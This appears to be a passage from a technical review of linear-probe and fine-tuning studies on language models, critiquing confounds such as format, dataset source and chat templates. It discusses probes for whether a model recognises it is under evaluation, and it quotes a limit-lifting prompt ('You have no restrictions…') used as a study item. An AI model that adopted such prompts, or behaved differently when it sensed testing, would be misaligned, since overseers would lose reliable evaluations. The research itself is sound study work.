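Accuracy on a third dataset, UltraFeedback, was between 60% and 63%. Across all nine pairs, preference optimisation changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. Accuracy peaked in the middle to late layers, for example around layer 15 of 28 in Qwen 3 0.6B on Nectar.

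HH-RLHF annotators agreed with one another on only about 63% of pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif treat this as roughly the limit for a probe's accuracy, but the limit is probably higher. If each pair has a better response and each annotator independently picks it with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.63 when q is about 0.755. A probe that always picked the better response would then match a single annotator's label about 75% of the time, so a score of 60% is well below the limit.

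A base model might also have seen the preference labels during pre-training. To rule this out, Galatolo and Beloucif tested Llama 2, released in July 2023, on Nectar, released that November. The probe reached 78.3%, about the same as on the newer models, so memorised labels can't explain the result.

Response length might still explain part of the probe's accuracy. The probe's errors on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated among pairs of similar length, while its errors on Nectar often involved responses of different lengths. Galatolo and Beloucif leave a length-controlled test for future work. They also trained a new probe on each model, so equal accuracy doesn't show that base and optimised models use the same direction.

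When small models are asked to judge the pairs themselves, their answers don't reflect whatever the probes detect. Qwen 3 0.6B chose the preferred response 50% of the time on all three datasets, no better than chance. Preference optimisation may therefore add more to what a model writes than to what it represents about quality.

On PRISM, which collects preferences from a more diverse group of people, the averages for chosen and rejected responses were distinct in plots of the base model but much closer after post-training. Galatolo and Beloucif take this as a sign that aligned models can't distinguish the preferences of people they weren't aligned with. But closer averages in a plot don't show that a probe would fail, and neither did the overlapping tasks in OLMo-2.

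### Solvable and unsolvable mathematics

Training on long reasoning might change representations more than preference optimisation does. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) compared instruct models with reasoning-trained models from the same families. The study used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and another predicted whether the model's response treated it as solvable.

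| Model | AUC, actual solvability | AUC, model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.655 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0.728 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (reasoning) | 0.872 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking (reasoning) | 0.851 | 0.929 |

The reasoning models also had higher AUC across layers, with most profiles peaking in the middle to late layers. Solvability was therefore easier to decode from the reasoning models, but this doesn't necessarily mean they represent the problem itself better.

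The probes used hidden states from text that each model wrote. A reasoning model that recognises more unsolvable problems will more often write that a problem can't be solved, and a probe on those words can then predict the correct label. For the reasoning models, the table covers only the final response, which comes after a long chain of reasoning. The comparison would be fairer if both models were given the same text, or if they were probed at the end of the problem, before writing anything.

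One prompt may also have leaked the label. Xiros and colleagues pooled several prompt conditions, including one, used only for unsolvable problems, that told the model the problem was very likely unsolvable and gave the possible reasons. If a quarter of the unsolvable examples came from this condition, a probe that detected only this prompt would have an AUC of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, not far below the 0.655 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The leak would affect both kinds of model, but it could widen the gap between them if reasoning models repeat or discuss the hint more.

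Xiros and colleagues also pushed hidden states along the two probes' directions to see whether the models would decline more of the unsolvable problems. The Qwen instruct models did, but without a rule restricting when to intervene, the 4B model also declined as many as 60% to 80% of the solvable ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 31B, the intervention shifted the hidden states as intended, but the models declined no more often than before.

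## Reasoning types: a perfect probe that read the format

In the solvability study, a hint that appeared only with unsolvable problems could have given away the label. The risk is greater when each class comes from its own dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up such a case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Their probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and they argue that it detected only the format of the problems. Their design makes the perfect score worthless as evidence about reasoning, but some of their follow-up tests are weaker than they look.

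### Three kinds of reasoning, three datasets

They gave 750 problems, 250 of each kind, to Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers, and switched off its long internal reasoning.

| Kind of reasoning | Dataset | Typical problem | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | A logic question about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | A school science question | 4 | 93.6% |
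| Abductive | αNLI | Which hypothesis best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

Probes trained on the last prompt token at each layer had held-out accuracy near chance in the early layers, rising to 100% at layer 32. A permutation test gave p < 0.0002. UMAP, a projection method with much the same uses as t-SNE, showed three clean clusters.

The probe's accuracy would start near chance and rise with depth even if the probe recognised only the dataset. Every prompt ends with the same words, so the last token's representation starts out the same for all problems and differs between them only after attention has brought information to it. The rising curve therefore doesn't establish that the model gradually settles on a way of reasoning.

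### Four controls

To find out what the probe had read, Sahoo and colleagues ran four checks:

1. They trained a probe to predict the dataset instead of the kind of reasoning. It also reached 100%.
2. They predicted the kind of reasoning from the number of answer options alone, and report an accuracy of 33.3%.
3. They kept only the two datasets with four options. The probe was still nearly perfect.
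4. They used a penalised linear regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%.

Predicting the dataset had to be as accurate as predicting the kind of reasoning, because every LogiQA problem is labeled "deductive" and no other problem is. The two probes solve the same task with different class names. This is the best argument against the original result, since the data can't show whether a probe detects deduction or only recognizes problems from LogiQA.

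The regression on the number of options should have scored higher than 33.3%. A rule that labels two-option problems "abductive" and four-option problems "deductive" gets 500 of the 750 right, or 66.7%, so something probably went wrong in the regression. The probe didn't need the number of options anyway, since LogiQA's passages and ARC's science questions also differ in length, topic and vocabulary.

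Sahoo and colleagues treat the drop to 33.5% as their key result, but it was close to inevitable. Subtracting what the dataset predicts means subtracting each class's average hidden state, so the remainders r in each class add up to zero. A probe with all its weights at zero gives every class a probability of 1/3. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class k is

(1/3) Σ r over all problems − Σ r over class k = 0 − 0 = 0

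The loss is convex, so a point with zero slope is the best fit, and the best probe can only guess. The regression's penalty and the use of held-out data make this argument approximate, but it would apply equally to a model that represented deduction, induction and abduction in completely different ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and suggest a milder version that removes the number of options and the response length but not the dataset. Until someone runs that version, format is enough to explain the 100%, but it may not be the whole explanation.

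### What a permutation test rules out

Sahoo and colleagues ran a permutation test, comparing the probe's real accuracy with its accuracy under 5,000 random shuffles of the labels. If no shuffle does as well, p = 1/5,001, just under 0.0002, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. But as in Nabi's shuffled-label control, shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the confound, so a probe that reads only the format will still score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones.

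Suppose 40 of 50 multiple-choice prompts have a property, and 10 of 50 free-form prompts do. A classifier that uses only the format is right 80% of the time. Ordinary label shuffles give about 50% accuracy, so 80% looks highly significant.

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) proposes shuffling the labels only within each level of the suspected confounder. In the example, every shuffle would still give the label to 40 multiple-choice prompts and 10 free-form prompts, so the format-only classifier would score 80% each time. A probe would have to score higher than 80% to show that it uses anything besides the format.

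They tried this on classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of people walking. The healthy participants were usually younger. The classifiers reached an AUC above 0.81, but shuffling within groups of similar age and the same gender still gave about 0.70. After the researchers matched patients and healthy participants on age and gender, the shuffled AUC fell to about 0.50.

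In the reasoning study, all the problems in a dataset have the same label, so shuffling labels within datasets would change nothing, and the probe would score 100% on every shuffle. The test would therefore provide no evidence for reasoning types, which is the correct result because these data can't separate the effect of the label from that of the dataset.

### Does the model reason in three ways?

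Sahoo and colleagues also looked for the three kinds of reasoning in the model's written answers. They wrote a description of each kind, used the model's last layer to turn the descriptions and answers into vectors, and matched each answer to the most similar description. The match agreed with the intended kind in 42.5% of cases. They conclude that the model reasons in largely the same way on all three datasets.

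With 750 answers, 42.5% is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, so the answers do differ in some way. The difference could be in reasoning or just in subject matter. The method was also not tested on answers whose kind of reasoning is already known, so the low agreement may reflect a poor measure.

To test for a causal effect, they added the direction from one class average to another at layer 32 while the model answered problems it had previously got wrong. It then got 40.0% of them right. Twenty random directions of the same length averaged 31.7%, and 5 of them did at least as well as the chosen direction, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

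This experiment used at most 15 problems, so the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one problem. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the test could reach it only if the chosen direction outperformed all 20. The result doesn't support the idea that the model uses these directions to reason, but a test this small could easily miss a real effect.

### Flat from the start

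The reasoning probe's accuracy at least varied across layers. In other studies, accuracy is near its ceiling at almost every layer, so comparing layers can't show where information is located in the model.

In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace computed directions for seven kinds of harmful request at layer 15 of Olmo 3 7B, across 39 checkpoints. Each direction runs from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones. The AUC was already about 0.9 or higher near initialisation and stayed close to 1 through post-training. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the directions could separate them by differences in wording, which survive even in a random network.

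When a language model reworded the test prompts, the AUC early in training dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose unevenly as training continued. In another test, which replaced the harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, the untrained model was close to chance at telling the harmful prompts from the harmless versions. Also paraphrasing the harmless versions brought back high scores early in training, probably because rewriting only one class introduced a new confound, a difference in style.

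The probe directions also changed during post-training, even though the AUC stayed flat. Directions from the instruction-tuned and later checkpoints were similar to one another but noticeably different from the base model's. When Maruyama and Pace steered the final model with directions from late pre-training, the effects were modest. Directions from post-training had much larger effects.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports probe accuracy that is flat across layers. A system prompt is the text that a developer puts before the user's message, such as "You are a kindergarten teacher." Usama and Chang combined 100 questions with 20 system prompts of five kinds: minimal, persona, safety, output format and area of expertise. One of the 20 was empty, as a baseline. The probe predicted the kind of prompt from the difference between the hidden states with and without the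 prompt. In 14 instruction-tuned models, accuracy was at least 85% in every layer and averaged 97.8%, with chance at 21%. CKA with the baseline dropped only in some layers, and it hardly dropped at all for safety prompts. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions but don't deeply act on them.

The probe may only have recognised individual prompts. The paper describes ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which all 19 non-empty prompts can appear in both the training and test data, with different questions. With thousands of dimensions, a linear rule could sort 19 prompts into five random groups just as well. The safety group included "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." A better test would train on three prompts of each kind and test on a held-out one.

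High CKA doesn't show that a prompt has no effect on a model either. CKA doesn't depend on the average hidden state, so it is 1 if a safety prompt adds the same vector to every token, even though a probe on the difference can detect the vector perfectly. Such a shift may change behaviour a lot, as adding the refusal direction did in Llama Instruct. Usama and Chang used activation patching to show that layers with low CKA affect the output, but they measured how much of each response looked like computer code, which has little to do with safety.

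### Matching the formats

The most direct remedy is to break the link between format and label in the training data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests. Devbunova added users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions and the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue test. The table shows how often probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each type of prompt as a test.

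| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue test | Users' requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four types | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the benchmark format. Its error on the rewritten requests was between 94.3% and 94.6% in all five layers that Devbunova tabulates, so comparing layers would not have revealed the problem. Rewriting requests in a formal academic style without changing their structure had almost no effect.

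Training on all four types rules out format as the only cue, but it doesn't rule out the source of the prompts. All the casual test prompts came from a single dialogue dataset, and every source appeared in both the training and test data, so the improved probe might have learned to recognise that dataset. A stricter test would use prompts from a source left out of training.

### Word counts and unfamiliar templates

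A word-only baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy can be matched without a language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

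GPT-4o also rewrote malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After a further paraphrase that changed the structure, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly.

The models may still represent harm. Tsatsos's probes clearly outperformed word counts on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A probe apparently relies on the easiest cue in its training data, even when the hidden states also contain a better one.

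The easiest cue can also determine when a property first seems to appear. Reblitz-Richardson compared four contrasts during the pre-training of OLMo-2 1B:

| Contrast | Word-only accuracy | Training step at which probes reach 70% |
|---|---|---|
| A moral word, such as "betrayed" or "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| A positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| A moral difference that depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 |
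| Correct or incorrect grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 |

Probes succeed earlier on datasets where a classifier that sees only the words does better. The order in which the probes succeed may therefore reflect the difficulty of the datasets rather than the order in which the model learns the properties. The same could be true of onset layers.

Reblitz-Richardson used the contrast that depends on context to test whether a probe would work on unfamiliar wording, which a word-only baseline can't show. For example, lying to parents "to protect her younger brother" differs morally from lying "to humiliate" him. The dataset's four kinds of sentence share almost none of the words that make the difference. Probes trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth were 84.8% accurate on the finished model, compared with 59.8% for word counts. Memorised words can't explain that result, though they could explain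 the results of the syntax probes that failed on new verbs.

Unfamiliar templates can also reveal differences between layers whose probes score about the same on the original template. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The same kind of probe worked on both types of statement in the middle layers. The early probes were reading something that reverses when a sentence contains "not", so their high scores on the original statements don't show that truth is represented from layer 4.

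### How much noise a probe tolerates

Reblitz-Richardson's own remedy for flat profiles is to measure fragility, the amount of noise that makes a trained probe fail. For each layer, the critical noise is

σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6

where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The original tests used five values of σ: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.

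Only noise along a linear probe's weights affects its output, so a correctly classified point at distance m from the boundary stays on the right side with probability Φ(m/σ). If all points are at that distance, accuracy falls to 0.6 when m/σ is about 0.25, so σ* is about 4m. Fragility therefore reflects this distance, which accuracy doesn't measure. But the measurement is coarse because it uses only five noise levels. Increasing the distance from 0.7 to 1 raises the recorded value from 3 to 10.

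The size of the hidden states distorts comparisons over time as well as between layers. During OLMo-2's accuracy plateau, critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to a common size, it changed little, from 13.8 to 15.0. At step 36,000, late layers tolerated seven times as much noise as early ones before rescaling and about twice as much after.

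The comparison of fine-tuned models held up better. The model trained on bare moral statements was still the most fragile after a correction for scale and a calculation that avoided the fixed noise levels. Its critical noise was 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. But the correction removed about two thirds of the difference, and the 95% interval for the gap between this model and the one trained on stories runs from 0.01 to 0.91. Fine-tuning can change the size of the hidden states, so anyone comparing the fragility of a base model and its tuned version should rescale both.

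Measuring a probe's fragility to noise doesn't help with confounds. A probe that distinguishes multiple-choice questions from conversation may tolerate a lot of noise because their formats differ so much.

### Chat templates in base-versus-tuned comparisons

Prompt format can confound a comparison between a base model and its tuned version, even if both receive the same questions. Developers usually train the tuned model on chats, with special markers around each message, while the base model has seen mostly plain text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given the chat format. The study therefore compared the base model on plain prompts with the tuned model on chat prompts, and notes that this mixes the effects of post-training and format.

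A chat template can move the onset layer without any change in the weights. Suppose a model computes whether a statement is true by layer 8, at the statement's final full stop. The template adds several tokens after the full stop, and attention might not carry the result to the last of them until layer 11. A researcher who always probes the last token would then find an onset at layer 8 with plain text and at layer 11 with the template.

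Counting back from the end of the prompt doesn't solve this. The markers before a response differ in length between model families, so the fourth-last token can have a different role in each (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026). Researchers need to choose the token by its role, such as the last token of the user's question. Mean pooling has a similar problem, because a long template can outweigh a short question in the average.

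Matching the wording removes only part of the confound. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and in one condition gives both the same phrasing, but the Instruct model keeps its chat template. The ten early attention heads with the strongest effects in the Instruct model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. Post-training may have strengthened these heads, but the template could also contribute to the difference, and choosing the heads by their strength in the Instruct model favours that model.

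A researcher can separate the two effects by running the tuned model with and without its template. In Zhou's comparison of how late predictions settle, adding the template accounted for 0.63, or just over half, of the difference between tuned and base models. The rest isn't purely the effect of post-training, since plain text is an unusual input for a model trained on chats. On continuations written by the base models, the template's effect was only 0.18 and could be zero, so one correction won't work for every text.

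Zhou's measure comes from an output-head readout, but prompts can also change a probe's layer profile. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, truth probes performed worse on simple facts when the prompts included questions about correctness, and the drop was concentrated in particular layers. If a base model's probe shows a similar dip when applied to a tuned model, the prompt alone could be the cause.

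The processing of the hidden states also has to match. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, probed four instruction-tuned models for 16 kinds of task and ranked the results by layer. The ranking from standardised hidden states had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from unprocessed vectors, and 0.101 with the ranking from vectors scaled to the same length. With just 215 prompts, Bouwens relies only on broad differences between early, middle and late layers.

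## Why late layers change most during fine-tuning

Since the early work on BERT, researchers have usually found that fine-tuning changes the last layers most. This could mean that the model represents the new task there. It could also mean that training changes late layers more regardless of the task, because they are close to the output.

The second explanation comes from backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change. It starts with the loss at the output and works backwards. Since h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ), the signal that reaches layer ℓ is

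∂loss/∂h(ℓ) = ∂loss/∂h(L) · (I + J(L−1)) ··· (I + J(ℓ))

where L is the last layer and J(j) contains the derivatives of Δ(j) with respect to h(j). The signal picks up one factor for every layer it passes through. If each factor shrank it by 10%, only 4% would be left after 30 layers. The factors can also enlarge it, so whether early layers really get a weaker signal depends on the model. Merchant and colleagues suspected this effect in BERT but didn't test it.

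### Equal steps for every layer

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested it with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, and two, Mamba and RWKV, had other designs. Billa ran 290 short texts through each model before and after training, averaged the hidden states over tokens, and compared them at seven depths with the Procrustes distance:

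distance = ‖X − YR‖

X and Y are the two sets of hidden states, centred and scaled to the same total size, and R is the rotation that brings Y closest to X. The distance is 0 if the sets differ only by a rotation and √2 (about 1.41) if they are uncorrelated. A line fitted to the seven distances slopes upward if change tends to grow towards the output.

Under ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs. This slightly overstates the evidence, because in 38 of the runs Billa froze the lower half of the network, which nearly guarantees a positive slope, and in another 38 the lower layers had smaller learning rates. But the smaller rates explain little, at least in BERT-base. When that model was trained to predict masked words, its slope was 0.257 with the same rate in every layer and 0.265 with smaller rates in the lower layers.

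For the main test, Billa rescaled the change to each layer after every training step:

new weights = W + (0.001 · ‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) · ΔW

Here W is the layer's weights and ΔW is the change the optimiser computes, before the rule rescales it. Suppose an early layer and a late layer both have weights of size 50, and the optimiser computes a change of size 0.01 for the early layer and 0.1 for the late one. The rule multiplies the early layer's change by five and halves the late layer's, so both layers move by 0.05. The direction of each change stays the same.

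This removes differences in step size, which are not quite the same as differences in gradient size. The AdamW optimiser already divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so a layer whose gradients are all ten times smaller takes steps of about the same size. Steps shrink mainly where the gradient keeps changing direction.

### Which models kept the slope

Billa applied this control to seven transformers with two kinds of layer. In a sequential block, the feed-forward network reads the output of the attention step. In a parallel block, both read the same input and the layer adds their outputs. The table shows the slopes for the model's original training objective, predicting words, and for SimCSE, a contrastive method that pulls together two noisy versions of the same sentence and pushes different sentences apart.

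| Model | Blocks | Word prediction, ordinary | Word prediction, equal steps | SimCSE, ordinary | SimCSE, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
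| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.216 | not tested |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.323 | not tested |

With two further objectives included, the slope persisted across the five smaller models in 10 of 12 runs with sequential blocks and, by Billa's count, in 2 of 8 runs with parallel blocks. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, it persisted in both kinds of model and was steeper in the parallel one. Billa concludes that change is concentrated near the output for several reasons, whose relative importance depends on the architecture, objective and model size.

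Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo-2 all use sequential blocks, so OPT is the most similar model in the table. Equal steps removed more than half of the slope in OPT-1.3B but increased it in OPT-125M. With one run at each size, it's hard to say what would happen at 7 billion parameters. Billa trained models of that size only with LoRA and without equal steps, and found positive slopes. All the runs used sentences from Wikipedia, and none used instruction tuning.

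Instruction tuning might still produce a steep slope, because in eight of the nine models in Billa's main analysis, objectives further from the pre-training objective had steeper slopes under ordinary training. Billa measured the distance between two objectives by comparing the gradients they produce at the last layer before any training.

### What a slope can hide

Equal steps moved the peak change in Pythia-160M to the middle of the network. The distance rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at 40% of the depth, then fell to 0.48 at the output. A straight line fitted to these distances has a slope of zero, even though the layers changed by different amounts.

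In OPT-125M, by contrast, SimCSE with equal steps gave distances between 1.12 and 1.19 at six of the seven depths, not far below the maximum of 1.41. Since most layers had already changed so much, the distance had little room to rise with depth. Billa argues that SimCSE gives the early layers of such models almost no gradient under ordinary training, so the rescaling mostly amplifies noise.

The control also increased the total change, although Billa chose the factor of 0.001 to keep it comparable. When Pythia-160M was trained on word prediction, its average distance over the seven depths was 0.14 in the ordinary run and 0.71 with equal steps. For BERT-base, the averages were 0.17 and 0.38. Some of the difference between the two conditions may therefore come from the larger total change.

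A positive slope could survive this control even if late layers have no special role. Each hidden state is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, so it inherits their changes. If 12 layers each contributed an independent change of the same size, the total change after layer ℓ would grow in proportion to √ℓ and be about 3.5 times as large at layer 12 as at layer 1. Hidden states often grow with depth too, which would offset some of this increase. Equal changes to the weights also needn't produce equal changes in the hidden states. A positive slope under this control is therefore only weak evidence that the task is represented late.

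### Stable middle layers that are worth training

The late layers may not be the best ones to train, even when they change most. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They describe the layers between 20% and 80% of the depth as stable and the last layers as highly sensitive.

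CKA similarity between the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model fell only slightly in the late layers, staying above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64 and ending at about 0.94. But the shift in the average hidden state grew from less than 1 in most layers to more than 12 at the end. Part of that increase is due to scale, because hidden-state vectors become much longer in the last layers.

They also fine-tuned the models on a separate task and measured how much the attention weights changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last one. Like Billa, they suggest that the training signal weakens as it passes back from the output to the earlier layers. Their measurements fit that explanation, but they had no equal-step control, so they couldn't rule out that the late layers actually needed to change more.

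To see which layers are worth training, they divided each network into five equal blocks and added LoRA to some of them, keeping the total number of trainable weights roughly constant. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with blocks counted from the input:

| Model | LoRA in all blocks | Best middle setting | Blocks trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 28% | 37.5% | Second |
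| OLMo-2 13B | 27% | 30% | Second to fourth |
| OLMo-2 32B | 29% | 32% | Second and third |

The largest gain, for OLMo-2 7B, is given as 10.2% in the paper's abstract, but the accuracies in the text differ by 9.5 points. Training only the last block did badly, giving 13.5% in the 1-billion-parameter model compared with 19% for training all blocks. Training only the first block of the 13-billion-parameter model gave 22%, five points below LoRA in all blocks.

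If the researchers used all 1,319 test questions, the standard error of a difference between two settings is about 1.8 points. The 7B model's gain is too large to be due to chance, but the larger models' three-point gains could be due to chance, especially since the table shows the best of several settings. Oddly, the 32B model scored lower than the 7B model, which suggests that the training or testing conditions held the larger models back.

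Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting toxic text, when they divided the 13B model into ten blocks and trained one block at a time. Accuracy was 45.0% for the first block, 47.7% for the fifth and 38.2% for the last.

One reason may be that later layers can build on a change in the middle of the network, while a change in the last layers can affect little beyond how the model turns the final hidden state into a word. Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument.

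Billa found little support for applying LoRA only to the layers that change most. On BERT-base, this gave a loss of 2.44 on masked words, compared with 2.31 for randomly chosen layers. Spreading the same number of trainable weights over all layers did better than either, at 2.26. In Mamba, where nearly all the change is close to the output, the layers that changed most beat random ones in five of six comparisons, but mostly by small margins.

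### Change and causal importance

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares the layers that change most with the layers the fine-tuned model relies on. The researchers fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on two datasets each for sentiment, question answering and translation.

They identified the important parts with edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. Activation patching would need a separate run for every edge, and even a small model has thousands. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

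1. Run the model on an ordinary input, such as "a sometimes tedious film".
2. Run it again with the crucial information hidden, here the word "tedious", and record how each component's activation changes.
3. Use backpropagation to find how sensitive the model's preference for the right answer is to each component's input.
4. Multiply the change by the sensitivity to get a score for each edge, average over many inputs, and keep the 400 edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

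This method treats the model as linear near the original input, so the researchers checked its results with real interventions. Keeping only the top 400 edges preserved at least 90% of performance. Replacing the signals on those edges with signals from the corrupted input reduced performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%, so the method found edges that matter more than most, but others matter too.

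CKA between the base and fine-tuned models fell to about 0.7 to 0.9 in the last tenth of the layers, where the hidden states changed most. The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. The researchers call the relationship between change and importance weak but don't give an overall correlation.

A weak relationship isn't very surprising, because the edge scores come from the fine-tuned model alone. They show which components the model relies on for the task, including ones that pre-training built and fine-tuning barely changed. Finding where fine-tuning made the difference requires undoing it in some layers and measuring the effect.

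In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) further fine-tuned five chat models on five datasets. They then restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the loss rose. It tended to rise most in layers where hidden states had already changed quickly from one layer to the next before the extra training. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these were layers 8 to 14 of 32.

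Restoring middle layers may look more harmful than it is, because the layers above have adapted to the tuned weights and now receive unfamiliar inputs. But Liu and colleagues also trained five middle layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat with all the others frozen, and the loss fell faster than when they trained five layers where hidden states changed slowly. This is consistent with the OLMo-2 results.

This finding may not apply to instruction-tuning a base model. Across the chat models, the rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the loss after restoring it was between −0.51 and −0.97. For the Llama-2-7B base model, the correlation was weak or absent, between −0.31 and 0.15.

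### The same models on web text and on instructions

How much the late layers appear to change also depends on the text used for the comparison. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar last-token hidden states in each model, then counted how many of these neighbours the two models shared. With 2,048 web texts, the models would share about 0.5% of neighbours by chance.

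Corresponding layers of the two models agreed well at every depth on web text, but on prompts from an instruction-following test, agreement was much lower in the late layers. Merchant and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the input text in BERT.

As with the translation prompts in Llama 2, the late layers may differ only because the two models predict different next words, even if both represented the request in the same way a few layers earlier. Comparing hidden states at an earlier token, such as the last token of an instruction that comes before a question, would reduce this problem. But like CKA, neighbour overlap can't show whether a particular property has become easier or harder to decode.

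### A probe profile that straightened, in a vision model

Probing a model before and after fine-tuning can show whether changes in the late layers affect how probe accuracy varies across layers. The clearest recent example uses a vision model. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of the pre-trained model, fine-tuned it on new images and probed it again. When the new images were very different from the pre-training data, probe accuracy before fine-tuning peaked in the middle layers and then declined. After fine-tuning, it rose through the last layer.

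One would expect peak probe accuracy to move to the final layer if the new classifier took its input from that layer, as is usual in image classification. Training would then separate the classes in the same representations that the last probe uses. The peak could move without the middle layers losing any information, because probe accuracy in the late layers only has to rise above theirs.

A language model's final layer has to predict the next token, and a property such as the topic of a text may matter little for that. Probes on language models without further fine-tuning do often work best before the final layer. In nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, Odonnat and colleagues found that probes worked best 50% to 70% of the way through the layers, on average over 24 text classification tasks.

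But most of that advantage came from probing activations just after the layer's second normalisation step. With ordinary hidden states, probes at 60% of the depth were on average only about half a percentage point more accurate than probes at the last layer across the nine models. A study of how fine-tuning changes accuracy across layers would therefore need a task with a larger gap between them, or many thousands of test items.

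A replication in a language model would also have to separate the effects of the classifier, the training signal and the amount of training. It could go like this:

1. Choose a base model and a property whose probe accuracy clearly peaks in the middle layers.
2. Fine-tune one copy with a classifier on the last layer, as in vision. Fine-tune a second copy to write the label as text, and a third on an unrelated task for the same number of steps.
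3. Train new probes at every layer of all four models, using the same plain text and a word-only baseline, and test them on texts from a source left out of training.
4. Repeat the fine-tuning with equal relative steps in every layer, matching the total change in the hidden states to that of the ordinary runs.

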